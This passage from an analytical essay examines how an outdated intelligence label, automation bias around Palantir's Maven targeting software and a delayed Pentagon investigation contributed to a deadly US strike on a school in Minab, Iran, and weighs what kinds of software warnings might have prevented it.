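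In September, however, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation said overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Staff using Maven did in minutes what had once taken hours. Some reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. Erfan's own summary does not fully support his headline that the Pentagon "blames AI".

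Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags problems that people have missed. This suggests that software could have looked for this kind of error, though it doesn't prove that the old version broke any promise.

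The March and September reports can both be true. People wrote the wrong label, and AI may have played no part in creating it. If staff then checked less because they thought Maven was checking for them, automation bias helped the error go unnoticed. They would have missed it because Maven didn't flag it, just as participants in Skitka's flight simulator missed events that their automated aid didn't flag. This is an inference, though, because the public evidence doesn't show what anyone at the command saw on screen that week.

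More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon has still not published findings that answer the question.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that a human made the final decision. His claim fits US doctrine, under which commanders decide what to strike, and no report contradicts it. But it doesn't establish what that person knew. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth that the school was on lists of "verified" targets. A commander who sees a naval base labeled "verified" has little reason to look for a playground, and the label doesn't show that the verification is years old.

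At a 16 September congressional hearing on the subject, witnesses warned that AI-supported targeting may move faster than people can check it, as Oliverio reported. Their warning is compatible with Amodei's statement, since a person can make the final decision on every target and still have no practical way of noticing that one of them is a school.

### The investigation

The US military knew early on that it had probably hit the school. Analysts normally assess the results of a strike in three stages. According to Cohen's sources, they finished the first two within a week and concluded that the United States was responsible. The Intercept (2026) reports that President Trump nevertheless told reporters on 7 March that Iran had done it.

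The Pentagon announced a separate investigation that month, led by a general from outside the command that carried out the strike. The general submitted his report in April, and the command then held on to it. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the assessment, in which analysts review all relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay came from mistakes that went back years and involved several layers of the organisation.

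In July Trump accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but doubted there could be a conclusive report. At the end of November, nine months after the strike, the findings were still unpublished.

The delay has a practical drawback. One source told CNN that the command had shared what investigators learned in interviews with only a handful of officers, although others still choosing targets in Iran could have used it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a person or a machine decides. By that standard, the military has so far failed to use much of what it could have learned from Minab.

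In its early analysis, Just Security thought a war-crimes case unlikely because nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. It considered a case for dereliction of duty more realistic, because that military offence requires only that someone culpably neglected a duty they knew or should have known about. CNN's later report of warnings about old data, if accurate, strengthens the dereliction case. The warnings were general, so they don't prove that any commander knew about the school, but they make it harder to argue that nobody knew the entries needed checking.

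### Answers, warnings and the school

The children might still have died if Maven had only answered questions, because the objection about unasked questions applies fully here. If an officer had asked when someone last checked the building, a correct answer would have been alarming. But nothing published so far suggests that anyone asked about the school before the strike, and an officer preparing hundreds of targets had no particular reason to single out that building.

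Changing the form of the output would also have left the main mistake in place, because the mistake was a wrong answer to a factual question. The record listed the building as military, so the officer would have started from the same false fact whether the screen showed "strike" or "military, part of naval base". The argument about values doesn't support the change either, since officers with an L of 5 and an L of 200 would both hold fire if they knew that the building was a school full of children.

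People have made the same error without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. A stronger argument for having AI only answer questions is that it would slow the planning of strikes. If Maven had supplied only facts, officers would have had to assemble the strike plans themselves, and they might not have reached a low-priority site on the first day. That would have delayed the strike without correcting the error in the site's record.

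Unprompted warnings may not be enough to prevent strikes based on old data, because the military already had such warnings. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), alerts built into the platform on which staff develop targets indicated that the data were old, but commanders went ahead with the strike.

A more specific warning might have worked better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 entries are out of date and ten of the sites have since become civilian. If all 1,000 carry the same warning, an officer has almost no way to know which ones to worry about, and checking them for an hour each takes 1,000 hours. Suppose instead that software compares each site with public maps and business listings, catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 20 others. The officer then has 28 hours of checking, and more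 than a quarter of the flags are right. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so the information was available, and some targeting experts have proposed an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people can. That is plausible for searching a business directory but less certain for recognising a school from above. Air Force Times cites a 2024 report in which Maven's software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old by AI standards, and the current system may be much better. But even excellent software couldn't have shown anyone the analyst's 2019 note while the tool that held it was unconnected.

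A specific warning would also have needed someone willing to act on it. I think the worst decision at Minab was to put the naval base at the front of the queue for bombing when it was near the back of the queue for checking. Analysts had good reason to update mobile missile launchers first, because those could kill American troops within hours. The fixed sites could wait for a check, and for the same reason the strikes on them could have waited too. Commanders can ignore a warning that only appears on a screen. One that keeps a target off the list until a named person records a new check would have forced them to wait or to put their names to the exception.

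Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Such features would have helped less in Gaza, if Abraham's sources are right. Lavender already gave answers as scores, and the officers knew that about one in ten was wrong. Software could have warned them that a man's phone had recently changed hands, but an officer with 20 seconds per name would not have had time to find out who had it.
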